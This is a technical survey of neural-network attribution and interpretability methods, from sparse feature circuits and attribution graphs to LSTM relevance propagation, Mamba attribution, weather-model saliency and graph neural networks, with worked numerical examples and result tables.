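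Raters found features easier to interpret than neurons, giving randomly chosen features an average interpretability score of 52.8 out of 100 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that a broader group's ratings would have varied more.

Gradient × activation needs only a small addition to score features. Let g be the gradient of the target with respect to x. Feature i adds fᵢvᵢ to x, so its score is fᵢ(g · vᵢ). Suppose x = (2.3, 0.9), b is zero, and two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have activations 1.7 and 1. Together they give (2.3, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0, 0.1). If g = (1, 2), the features score 1.7 and 2.2 and the error scores 0.2, which add up to 4.1, the score of x as a whole.

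### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues build a circuit out of such features in five steps:

1. Run the model, and at each chosen point replace x with the sum above. The sum includes the error, so the model's output doesn't change.
2. Treat the error as a separate node and apply a stop-gradient to it. In code, the error is x minus the reconstruction, so raising a feature would otherwise lower the error by the same amount, and every feature's gradient would be zero.
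3. Copy the gradient that arrives at x directly to the earlier layers, because the stop-gradient would otherwise distort it.
4. Score each node by integrated gradients between its values on two prompts, using ten points. Keep the nodes above a threshold. A single gradient, as in attribution patching, was usually accurate too but underestimated some effects in the earliest layers.
5. Score each connection from a node u to a later node d, and keep the strongest.

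With z as the target and ũ as the value of u on the other prompt, the score of a connection is

E(u → d) = (∂z/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − ũ)

For connections between the residual streams of successive layers, they subtract the routes through attention and feed-forward nodes, which have their own connections.

The test task was verb agreement, with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". Fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance when everything outside the circuit was set to its average value, whereas about 1,500 neurons reproduced only half. The comparison is biased towards features, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those in the attention and feed-forward layers did less harm.

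Using the features to repair a classifier gives better evidence for them. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could use gender instead of profession. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to the task, including one for words associated with women. Removing them raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. Removing 55 neurons chosen with the help of the balanced set's gender labels gave an accuracy of only 75.5%.

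### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's output into features but doesn't change the computation inside the layer. The path from one feature to another may therefore pass through a nonlinear feed-forward layer, where a gradient is reliable only for small changes. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the feed-forward layer with sparse features that predict the layer's output from its input.

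*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Substituting the transcoder for all of a model's feed-forward layers gives a replacement model.

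To explain a particular prompt, a local replacement model adds the transcoder's errors back as constants and holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model. It then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearity is in the features, each of which adds up its inputs and stays at zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold.

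The effect of feature s on the summed input of a later feature t is then linear:

A(s → t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's input with respect to aₛ, computed with stop-gradients on the attention weights, the divisors and the original feed-forward outputs. One backward pass from t gives the effects of all earlier features on t.

Suppose s has activation 2 on an earlier word and adds its activation times (1, 1) to the residual stream there. An attention head reads that position after normalisation has divided the vector by 2, gives it an attention weight of 0.5 and copies it unchanged to the current position. Feature t takes the dot product of what arrives with (3, 1). Then

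wₛₜ = (1 × 3 + 1 × 1) × 0.5 / 2 = 1

A(s → t) = 2 × 1 = 2

If an error node contributes another 0.5, the input to t is 2.5. Halving the activation of s lowers this to exactly 1.5 in the local replacement model. The calculation is only approximate for the original model, because halving s might also lower the attention weight, say to 0.4, and s would then contribute 0.8 instead of 1.

An attribution graph shows these effects as connections between features, input tokens, error nodes and output logits. Features can act through other features, so Ameisen and colleagues compute each node's total influence on the output. They express the absolute size of each connection as a share of the total entering the receiving node, multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths. In the example, s supplies 2/2.5 = 0.8 of the input to t. If t supplies half of the logit's input and s supplies another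 0.1 directly, the influence of s is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. Dropping nodes with little influence makes a graph about ten times smaller but reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku contains separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. One path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5", another puts the sum near 92, and together they favour 95.

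### How well the graphs match the model

Without the error corrections, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

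The local replacement model matches the original output by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two models compute it the same way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features in the addition problem, Haiku answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. But when they reversed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91, not the 92 expected if both last digits were 6. On 20 other prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72.

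These tests are less demanding than they appear. The researchers held the attention weights fixed during the changes, so one feature's direct effect on another was almost guaranteed to match the graph, and only the indirect effects really tested it. To change the answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, and they typically reported the layer range with the largest effect.

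In a broader test, they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Short steps in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains.

### Dependence on the dictionary

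Error nodes have no incoming connections, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, with the request disguised by scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

The learned set of features, or dictionary, also determines how finely a graph divides a concept. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features became more specialised as the dictionary grew, so although a larger dictionary reduces the error, it may split one idea into many nodes.

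The graph also depends on the type of transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps the original model takes.

The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. In Haiku, features for known people and answerable questions suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers at all, a researcher has to add those inactive features to the graph by hand.

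Training a dictionary takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with five million features for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Drawing graphs is much easier once a dictionary exists, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents a free library that draws them for popular open-weights models.

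### Why attention goes where it does

As in CP-LRP, holding attention weights fixed leaves out why the heads attended where they did. For example, when Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the attribution graph shows only that the model copied the name from its earlier occurrence. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds similar graphs for the image generator FLUX.1 and has the same limitation.

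Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of it by attributing attention scores to pairs of features. An attention score is a product of two vectors, one from each position. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢⱼ fᵢ hⱼ (vᵢᵀWuⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here fᵢ and vᵢ are the activations and directions of features at the reading position, hⱼ and uⱼ are those at the position being read, and W combines the head's query and key maps. Suppose the reading position has features A and B with activations 2 and 1, and the position being read has feature C with activation 3. If the bracket is 0.5 for A with C and −0.2 for B with C, the pairs contribute 3 and −0.6, so the score is 2.4. Crediting each pair as a whole avoids dividing its contribution between the two features.

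In the "Sally" example, the pairs suggested that the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers selected 3–10% of the heads and suppressed the effect of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on their attention to the first "Sally". Haiku then predicted generic aunts' names. When the researchers also held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating.

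For a multiple-choice question, the important pairs involved "correct answer" features on the correct option. The original attribution graph had shown only that Haiku copied the letter B.

The method explains attention scores but not how positions compete in the softmax, so researchers still have to look for that competition by hand. It also involves many feature pairs. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 for each head and each pair of positions.

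Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads carry each connection. The number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed, so they place a sparse autoencoder after every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. This puts the original feed-forward layers back in the paths, so the effects of features along those paths are no longer linear.

Two other approaches reduce the number of parts to examine. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small groups of directions in a head's queries and keys that correspond to readable concepts, and divides the attention scores among them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that most attention weights become zero. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than ordinary GPT-2 to account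 for 90% of the attribution. However, the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

### A replacement model for vision transformers

An image has hundreds of patches, so a graph with a separate node for each feature on each patch would be unreadable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) averages each feature over the patches and follows features only along the residual stream. The method selects the k most important features in the last layer, then the k features in the previous layer most strongly connected to them, and so on back to the start. It computes the connections with LibraGrad's corrected gradients.

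The table shows faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, averaged over circuit sizes. It covers three vision transformers trained differently: a supervised classifier (ViT), DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, ordinary gradient | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Neurons, corrected gradient | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
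| Features, ordinary gradient | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, corrected gradient | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Evidence for the connections inside the circuits is weaker. On ViT, ablating a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activations of its later features by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits.

The circuits still helped find a flaw in the model. The circuit for a photograph of a freight car included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. Ablating one such misleading feature for each of seven classes made the model better at telling real examples from images with only the misleading feature. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. But since the graph bypasses the attention and feed-forward layers, it cannot show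 how they turn one feature into another.

### Neurons or features?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons and a weak attribution method. A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinearity to each hidden neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to specialise. A linear map then mixes these neurons into the layer's output, whose entries are not encouraged to specialise in this way. But Marks and colleagues counted entries of layer outputs and of the residual stream as neurons. The vision study builds its circuits in the residual stream, so its neurons probably have the same disadvantage.

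Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on a verb-agreement task and found that circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. Sparse autoencoder features still did somewhat better than hidden neurons when all were ranked by integrated gradients. That gap closed when they switched to relevance patching, which here also held attention weights constant. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour.

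Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders did better than hidden neurons on every measure. For this comparison, however, the researchers set every neuron with an activation below a chosen threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this differs from running the same gradient tracing on the neurons directly.

They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, of which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could usually make the model name the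 state instead of its capital.

However, a small circuit can still be hard to read. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But neurons need no dictionary and leave no reconstruction error, so Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary method with hidden neurons.

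Such a comparison also depends on how researchers rank the units. In the vision study, correcting the gradient raised the faithfulness of neuron circuits by 35 percentage points on ViT but only 2 on CLIP. In their work on Matryoshka attribution, Arora and colleagues instead used learned masks to rank both hidden neurons and autoencoder features, and gave the autoencoder's error a separate score.

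## What changes in models that process a sequence step by step?

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the hidden state. The simplest version has a single number as its state:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here xₜ is the input at step t, and a is the share of the old state that survives each step. Writing out the earlier states gives

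hₜ = xₜ + a·xₜ₋₁ + a²·xₜ₋₂ + …

The gradient of the state with respect to an input k steps back is therefore aᵏ. For a = 0.9 and k = 50, this is about 0.005. This is why gradient maps for recurrent networks tend to be bright at the end of the sequence and dark at the beginning. Whether the dark region is a mistake depends on how much information about the early inputs the network still retains.

### Forgotten inputs and faded gradients

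In the linear example, the tiny gradient correctly measures the input's influence. An input of 1 from fifty steps ago adds only 0.005 to the state, so removing it would change the state by only that amount.

A nonlinear model can remember an input perfectly and still have almost no gradient there. Take

hₜ = tanh(3hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

with a starting state of 0, a first input of 2 and zeros after that. The state jumps to 0.96, settles at 0.995 and stays there. With a first input of −2 it settles at −0.995, and with 0 it stays at 0, so the final state depends entirely on the first input. But tanh is nearly flat at 0.995, and each further step multiplies the gradient by 3 × (1 − 0.995²) ≈ 0.03. Ten such steps leave less than 10⁻¹⁴ of it.

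Integrated gradients would also fail here in practice, though in theory it should fix the problem because its scores must add up to the full change of 0.995. Over fifty steps, even a tiny positive first input grows until the state reaches 0.995, so the whole rise happens very close to the baseline. The usual 20 to 300 points on the path would miss it.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) keep a separate memory cell c to hold information for longer:

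cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate fₜ, the input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ lie between 0 and 1. These gates and the new content gₜ all depend on the current input and the previous output. Along the cell, the gradient is multiplied by fₜ at each step, so a forget gate of 0.95 leaves about 8% of it after fifty steps. The stored content shrinks by the same factor, so the smaller gradient reflects ordinary forgetting. An LSTM can also latch onto an early input, as in the tanh example, because its gates and new content depend on its earlier outputs.

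Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) named the problem and tested it in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They approximated the decay per step as oₜ(1 − tanh²(cₜ))fₜ. This overstates the decay along the cell, because the output gate and tanh apply only once, at the final readout. Their experiments, which are more informative, used generated sequences of 100 steps with 100 noisy features per step. They added 1 to a block of features for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block lay in the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They then compared the gradient map with the input, using an overlap score that is 0 when the two don't overlap. Each table entry gives accuracy and overlap.

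| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% / 0.000 | 98.6% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.019 |
| LSTM with attention over its states | 100% / 0.048 | 100% / 0.048 | 100% / 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100% / 0.103 | 100% / 0.124 | 100% / 0.110 |

The plain LSTM classified sequences with an early block no better than chance, so its map could not be expected to highlight the block. With a middle block, it was right 98.6% of the time and must have used the block, yet the map highlighted only the last few steps, which held pure noise. The gradient had faded even though the LSTM still retained information from the block. All the overlap scores are low, partly because the measure counts the noise in the input as well as the block.

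The researchers' own remedy is input-cell attention, which gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at every step. This gives the gradient a short route to each input. But it requires training a different network, whose map does not explain the original one.

A test on brain scans by Ismail and colleagues shows that a plain LSTM's map can miss features the network relies on. The network had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording of the task followed by a rest period. The rest period held no useful information, since networks trained on it alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the top-scoring tenth of the LSTM's features came from the rest period, and removing that tenth lowered accuracy by only 2%. Removing the features ranked highest in the input-cell network's map instead lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 6%.

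### LRP with constant gates

LRP avoids fading by dividing the score among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed, regardless of the local slope. In the tanh example, the later inputs are all zero, so each step passes its entire score back to the previous state, and the first input receives the full 0.995.

For an LSTM, LRP also needs a rule for the products of gates and signals. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Arras, Montavon and colleagues gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies this by arguing that gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. In code, this rule amounts to a stop-gradient on each gate, much as CP-LRP later treated attention weights.

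If we treat the gates as constants, the cell is a weighted sum of what the network wrote into it. Suppose one step writes 0.8 to an empty cell, and the next has a forget gate of 0.9 and writes 0.3. The cell then holds 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02. If the cell's relevance is 5.1, splitting it in proportion to 0.72 and 0.30 gives 3.6 to the first step's content and 1.5 to the second's.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested the rule on arithmetic, where the right answer is known. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to take two numbers in a sequence and subtract the second from the first. The scores should rise with the first number (a correlation of 1), fall as the second rises (−1), and not depend on the distractor numbers.

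| Method | First number | Second number | Share of scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| LRP, half to the gate | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% |
| LRP, in proportion to the two values | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |

AttnLRP's rule for products, which splits relevance equally between the two factors, failed badly here. It probably failed because this version of LRP then passes the gate's whole share back through its sigmoid, which outputs ½ even when its input is zero. AttnLRP's softmax rule instead assigns such constant output to a bias term. A halving rule may therefore work only with a suitable rule for the function that produces the gate.

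Leave-one-out did poorly as well. Arras and colleagues suggest that the networks got confused because every training sequence had contained two relevant numbers.

Gradient × input passed this test but did less well on real text. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from film reviews, starting with the highest-scored, and expressed the loss of accuracy as a percentage of the loss from using leave-one-out scores. LRP with constant gates reached 97%, gradient × input 66% and the halving rule −3%, which was slightly worse than removing random words.

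The rule can miss an input that matters only through its effect on a gate. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) warn that a network may use its gates while they receive no relevance, which can make the scores inconsistent. They changed the LSTM so that external inputs enter only through the content, not the gates. The subtraction test doesn't show how serious this problem is in an ordinary LSTM, because Arras and colleagues left out separate inputs marking which numbers to use. They left them out because they were unsure what score a marker should get.

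Words that modify others can keep some of their credit, since they also add content to the cell. In two-word phrases such as "not good" that the network classified as negative, the average score towards that class was 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word.

### Time steps and features

A word's score is normally the sum over its whole embedding, so an explanation doesn't need to identify which entry mattered. In a hospital record or a brain scan, each entry is a separate measurement, so a useful explanation has to identify both the time and the measurement.

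Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether common methods can do this. They built 70 synthetic datasets from ten layouts of informative cells and seven kinds of background signal, most with 50 features over 50 steps. They trained two types of LSTM, a temporal convolutional network (which slides filters along the time axis) and a transformer, and reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

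They tested each map by replacing its highest-scored cells with new values from the known background process. This kept the altered data similar to the training data, which avoids the main objection to deletion tests. They also measured precision, the share of highlighted cells that were informative, and recall, the share of informative cells that were highlighted.

The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature in them. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method, and many methods did little better than a random ranking. A steep fall in accuracy was also a poor sign of a good map, because in most cases the methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall.

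The data themselves could be explained with gradient maps. When Ismail and colleagues treated a whole time series as an image and trained an ordinary convolutional network on it, the gradient map picked out the informative cells. Maps were also readable when they rearranged the data into a single long series with one value per step. The maps were harder to read when time and features were separate dimensions, and they left the mathematical cause unexplained.

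Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores the two dimensions separately:

1. Compute an attribution map R for the original input.
2. Mask all the features at one time step, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes in its values. This is the step's time score.
3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, mask one feature at a time and compute a feature score in the same way.
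4. Multiply the two scores.

If a step has a time score of 5 and two of its features score 0.8 and 0.1, their final scores are 4 and 0.5. Both features would have looked important from the time score alone.

The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for the temporal convolutional network, where higher is better. The informative block was always in the middle in the first dataset, and its position varied in the second.

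| Method | Fixed block | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT with several baselines) | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling improved the gradient maps on both datasets, but they were still far from perfect. For an input with 50 steps and 50 features, it also requires computing 301 maps instead of one if only five steps pass the threshold, and up to 2,551 if more do. With that many computations, one could mask every cell directly and measure the change in the output.

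### Mamba as hidden attention

State-space models are recurrent networks that update their state linearly, which makes them fast on long sequences. Mamba, the best-known recent design, lets the coefficients depend on the input:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Aₜ controls how much of the old state the model keeps, Bₜ how much of the new input it adds, and Cₜ what it reads out from the state. An input can therefore make the model keep its old state or erase almost all of it.

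Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this recurrence in the same way as the simple one at the start. The output at position i becomes a weighted sum of the inputs up to that position:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ · (Aᵢ · Aᵢ₋₁ · … · Aⱼ₊₁) · Bⱼ

Take a state with one number and three steps, with B = 1, 0.5 and 1, A₂ = 0.9, A₃ = 0.2 and C₃ = 1. Then

y₃ = 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 × x₁ + 0.2 × 0.5 × x₂ + 1 × x₃ = 0.18x₁ + 0.10x₂ + x₃

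The table of α values serves as an attention matrix, so methods such as attention rollout apply. But the weights don't come from a softmax, so they may be negative and need not sum to 1. Mamba also has far more matrices than a transformer because it has a separate one for each channel. A small vision model has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf average the matrices over the channels, which could cancel weights of opposite sign.

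One experiment compared three kinds of map on a small vision model: the averaged weights alone, rollout, and a version that adds the target's gradient. Blacking out the highest-scored pixels first gave average accuracies of 17.3%, 18.8% and 16.6%, respectively (lower is better). Blacking out the lowest-scored pixels first gave 34.0%, 41.9% and 39.6% (higher is better). Compared with rollout, adding the gradient improved the first result but worsened the second, whereas on a similar transformer it improved both.

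The α values cover only the recurrence. A Mamba block also has a short convolution, activation functions and a gate that multiplies the output. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman et al., 2024) includes most of these in the matrix. *Differential Mamba* (2025) notes that the same view also applies to RWKV and Griffin, two other recurrent designs.

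### MambaLRP

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, looked for the places where gradient × input breaks conservation in a Mamba block. They found three and changed the backward pass at each:

- **Activation function.** Mamba uses SiLU, y = x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient × input gives 2.18. Treating σ(x) as a constant restores 1.76.
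- **Recurrence.** The coefficients Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the input, so the gradient has extra routes through them. The method applies a stop-gradient to all three.
- **Output gate.** The block multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate computed from the same input. The method halves the gradient here, as AttnLRP does at products.

When the coefficients are held constant, the gradient of yᵢ with respect to xⱼ is exactly αᵢⱼ. MambaLRP and hidden attention therefore describe the recurrence in the same way, but MambaLRP keeps each channel separate and follows the target's score through the rest of the network. It also holds the normalisation divisor constant and uses a γ-rule for convolutions.

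The table shows the area between the deletion curves for the two orders of removal, where larger is better. The first two columns are for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the third is for a vision model.

| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −1.91 | 0.21 |
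| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

On the biographies, gradient × input ranked words much worse than chance. The recurrence seems to cause most of this failure. Restoring the ordinary gradient in the recurrence cut MambaLRP's ImageNet score from 4.72 to 0.14. Restoring it at the output gate instead gave 4.02, and at the activation function 4.62. But in GIM's tests on transformers, correcting the products mattered most.

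Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to look for long-range memory. They had a small Mamba model continue 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and recorded the ten highest-scored tokens for each new word. Most were among the last few tokens, but others were spread throughout the text. In one case, earlier dates received high scores when the model supplied the year of an album's release. A method that suffered from vanishing gradients would probably have missed the distant tokens.

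### Later tests on Mamba

MambaLRP did less well on a copying task. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained models to repeat a sequence, so that each copied token has one obvious source. They measured how well each method ranked the true source above the other tokens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the first version of Mamba, MambaLRP scored 0.40 and hidden attention 0.84. Their own method, which splits each block's output into one vector per input token and scores each token by the length of its vector, scored 0.88.

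On a measure that covers only the top of the ranking, MambaLRP scored 0.20, against 0.22 for hidden attention and 0.27 for LaTIM, so its worst errors must have been further down. The task also tests something different from deletion. A model may need other tokens to keep its place in the sequence, and a faithful method should credit them, but this task counts that credit as an error.

LaTIM is also approximate, because the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the SiLU, and the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso apply the SiLU to each token's part separately and accept the error. They also trained a version of Mamba without this SiLU, for which the split is exact. LaTIM extends to Mamba-2, where it scored 0.98, compared with 0.79 for hidden attention.

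All the methods so far treat the coefficients as fixed, so when an input makes the model erase its memory, they don't attribute that effect to the input. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) runs VMamba, a vision model that scans the image along four routes, on the actual image and on a reference image. It then divides up the difference between the two logits and attributes part of it to the coefficients.

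The product of the step size, the input coefficient and the content enters the state. Suppose the step size changes from 1 to 2, the input coefficient from 1 to 3 and the content from 0 to 1, so that the product rises from 0 to 6. Averaging each factor's contribution over the orders in which they could change gives 1.17 to the step size, 1.67 to the input coefficient and 3.17 to the content. MambaLRP would give all 6 to the content. The averaged rule treats all three factors alike, so it doesn't depend on how the code groups them, unlike repeated halving.

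Kakati and Puhan's method did significantly better than MambaLRP on both sizes of VMamba when they replaced pixels with the mean colour, but no better when they used blurred pixels. They also found that switching off several mechanisms together does not change the output by the sum of their separate effects, even though the scores add up exactly.

These studies used pure Mamba models, while many newer designs alternate Mamba and attention layers. LRP works layer by layer, so one could apply MambaLRP's rules in the Mamba layers and AttnLRP's in the attention layers. But AttnLRP assigns relevance to the queries and keys that determine the attention weights, while MambaLRP assigns none to the coefficients that control the recurrence. Mixing them might therefore favour inputs that act through attention. Treating the attention weights as constants would at least make the two sets of rules consistent.

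### Repeated forecasts

Some models apply the same full network repeatedly, each time to its own previous output. A weather model may predict the next hour's weather from the current hour's, then use that forecast to predict the hour after. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, also work this way. To explain such a model, one has to choose a step, a target and a way to handle noise.

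The same prediction can be correctly attributed to different inputs, depending on how many steps the gradient is taken through. If rain moves east at 40 km an hour, a model that forecasts one hour at a time might predict rain in Paris five hours ahead. Differentiating only the last call attributes that prediction to rain 40 km west of Paris in the four-hour forecast. Differentiating through all five calls attributes it to rain 200 km west of Paris in the current weather.

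The target of a gradient attribution has to be a single number, but a weather forecast is a whole map. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) chose the average rainfall over a box around Paris. Their model covers France with a grid of 512 × 640 points about 2.5 km apart, with 21 quantities such as temperature and wind at each point. They examined how forecasts one and five hours ahead depended on the west–east wind high in the atmosphere.

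Noise can come from the model or from the attribution method. In a diffusion model, the starting noise partly determines the image, so a gradient explains the result for only one draw of noise. The weather model has no random input, but SmoothGrad adds noise to steady the map. Essafouri and colleagues found that this noise moved the bright areas and changed their brightness. The highest point of the map shifted by up to about 32 km for the one-hour forecast and 115 km for the five-hour one, while the forecast error rose by less than 1.5%.

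They offer two explanations. Some convolutional networks keep only the largest value in each small window, and noise can change which point that is, shifting the gradient to a neighbouring point. Noise can also redirect attention. But the highest point is an unstable measure. If a map has two peaks of nearly equal height, a slight change can move the maximum from one to the other while the map as a whole hardly changes.

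Averaging shifted maps blurs them. If one map has its peak at position 3 and another at position 5, the average has two peaks of half the height. WassersteinGrad computes the map that requires the least movement of "mass" to turn into each noisy map. In this example, that map has a single peak at position 4. This makes sense if both peaks are displaced copies of the same feature, but if the model really used positions 3 and 5, the method would highlight a position that neither map marked. The method also discards the signs of the gradients, although a variant restores them by multiplying the result by the plain gradient.

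To test the maps, Essafouri and colleagues took 100 cases of heavy rain in Paris and measured how often masking the highest-scored points harmed the forecast more than masking random ones. For forecasts five hours ahead, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762, SmoothGrad 0.757 and integrated gradients 0.739. The standard errors are about 0.017, so the gap between WassersteinGrad and SmoothGrad is too small to conclude that WassersteinGrad is more faithful.

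The method was much more stable than SmoothGrad. For the one-hour forecast, new noise changed the map's pattern about 21 times less, by one measure. But stability alone is weak evidence, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. It took 14.6 seconds per map, compared with 7.4 for SmoothGrad and 0.4 for a single gradient.

The noise may be part of the problem. The researchers disturbed each grid point independently, by a typical amount of 20% of the wind's whole range, whereas real wind varies smoothly from place to place. They suggest using disturbances that obey the physics of the atmosphere. Such disturbances would also show whether the bright areas still move when every input is plausible weather.

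## How is a graph neural network's prediction attributed to nodes, edges and paths?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a graph neural network passes information along those edges. Chemists use these networks to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. For example, acetaldehyde, CH₃–CH=O, is a chain of three atoms, C₁–C₂=O, if we leave out the hydrogens.

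In each layer, every atom adds up its neighbours' vectors and its own, and then transforms the sum. This is called message passing:

Z = ΛH

H′ = ReLU(ZW)

H has one row of features per atom, and W contains learned weights. Λ is a table with a 1 for every bonded pair of atoms and for every atom paired with itself (a self-loop). After the last layer, a readout combines the atoms' vectors into a prediction.

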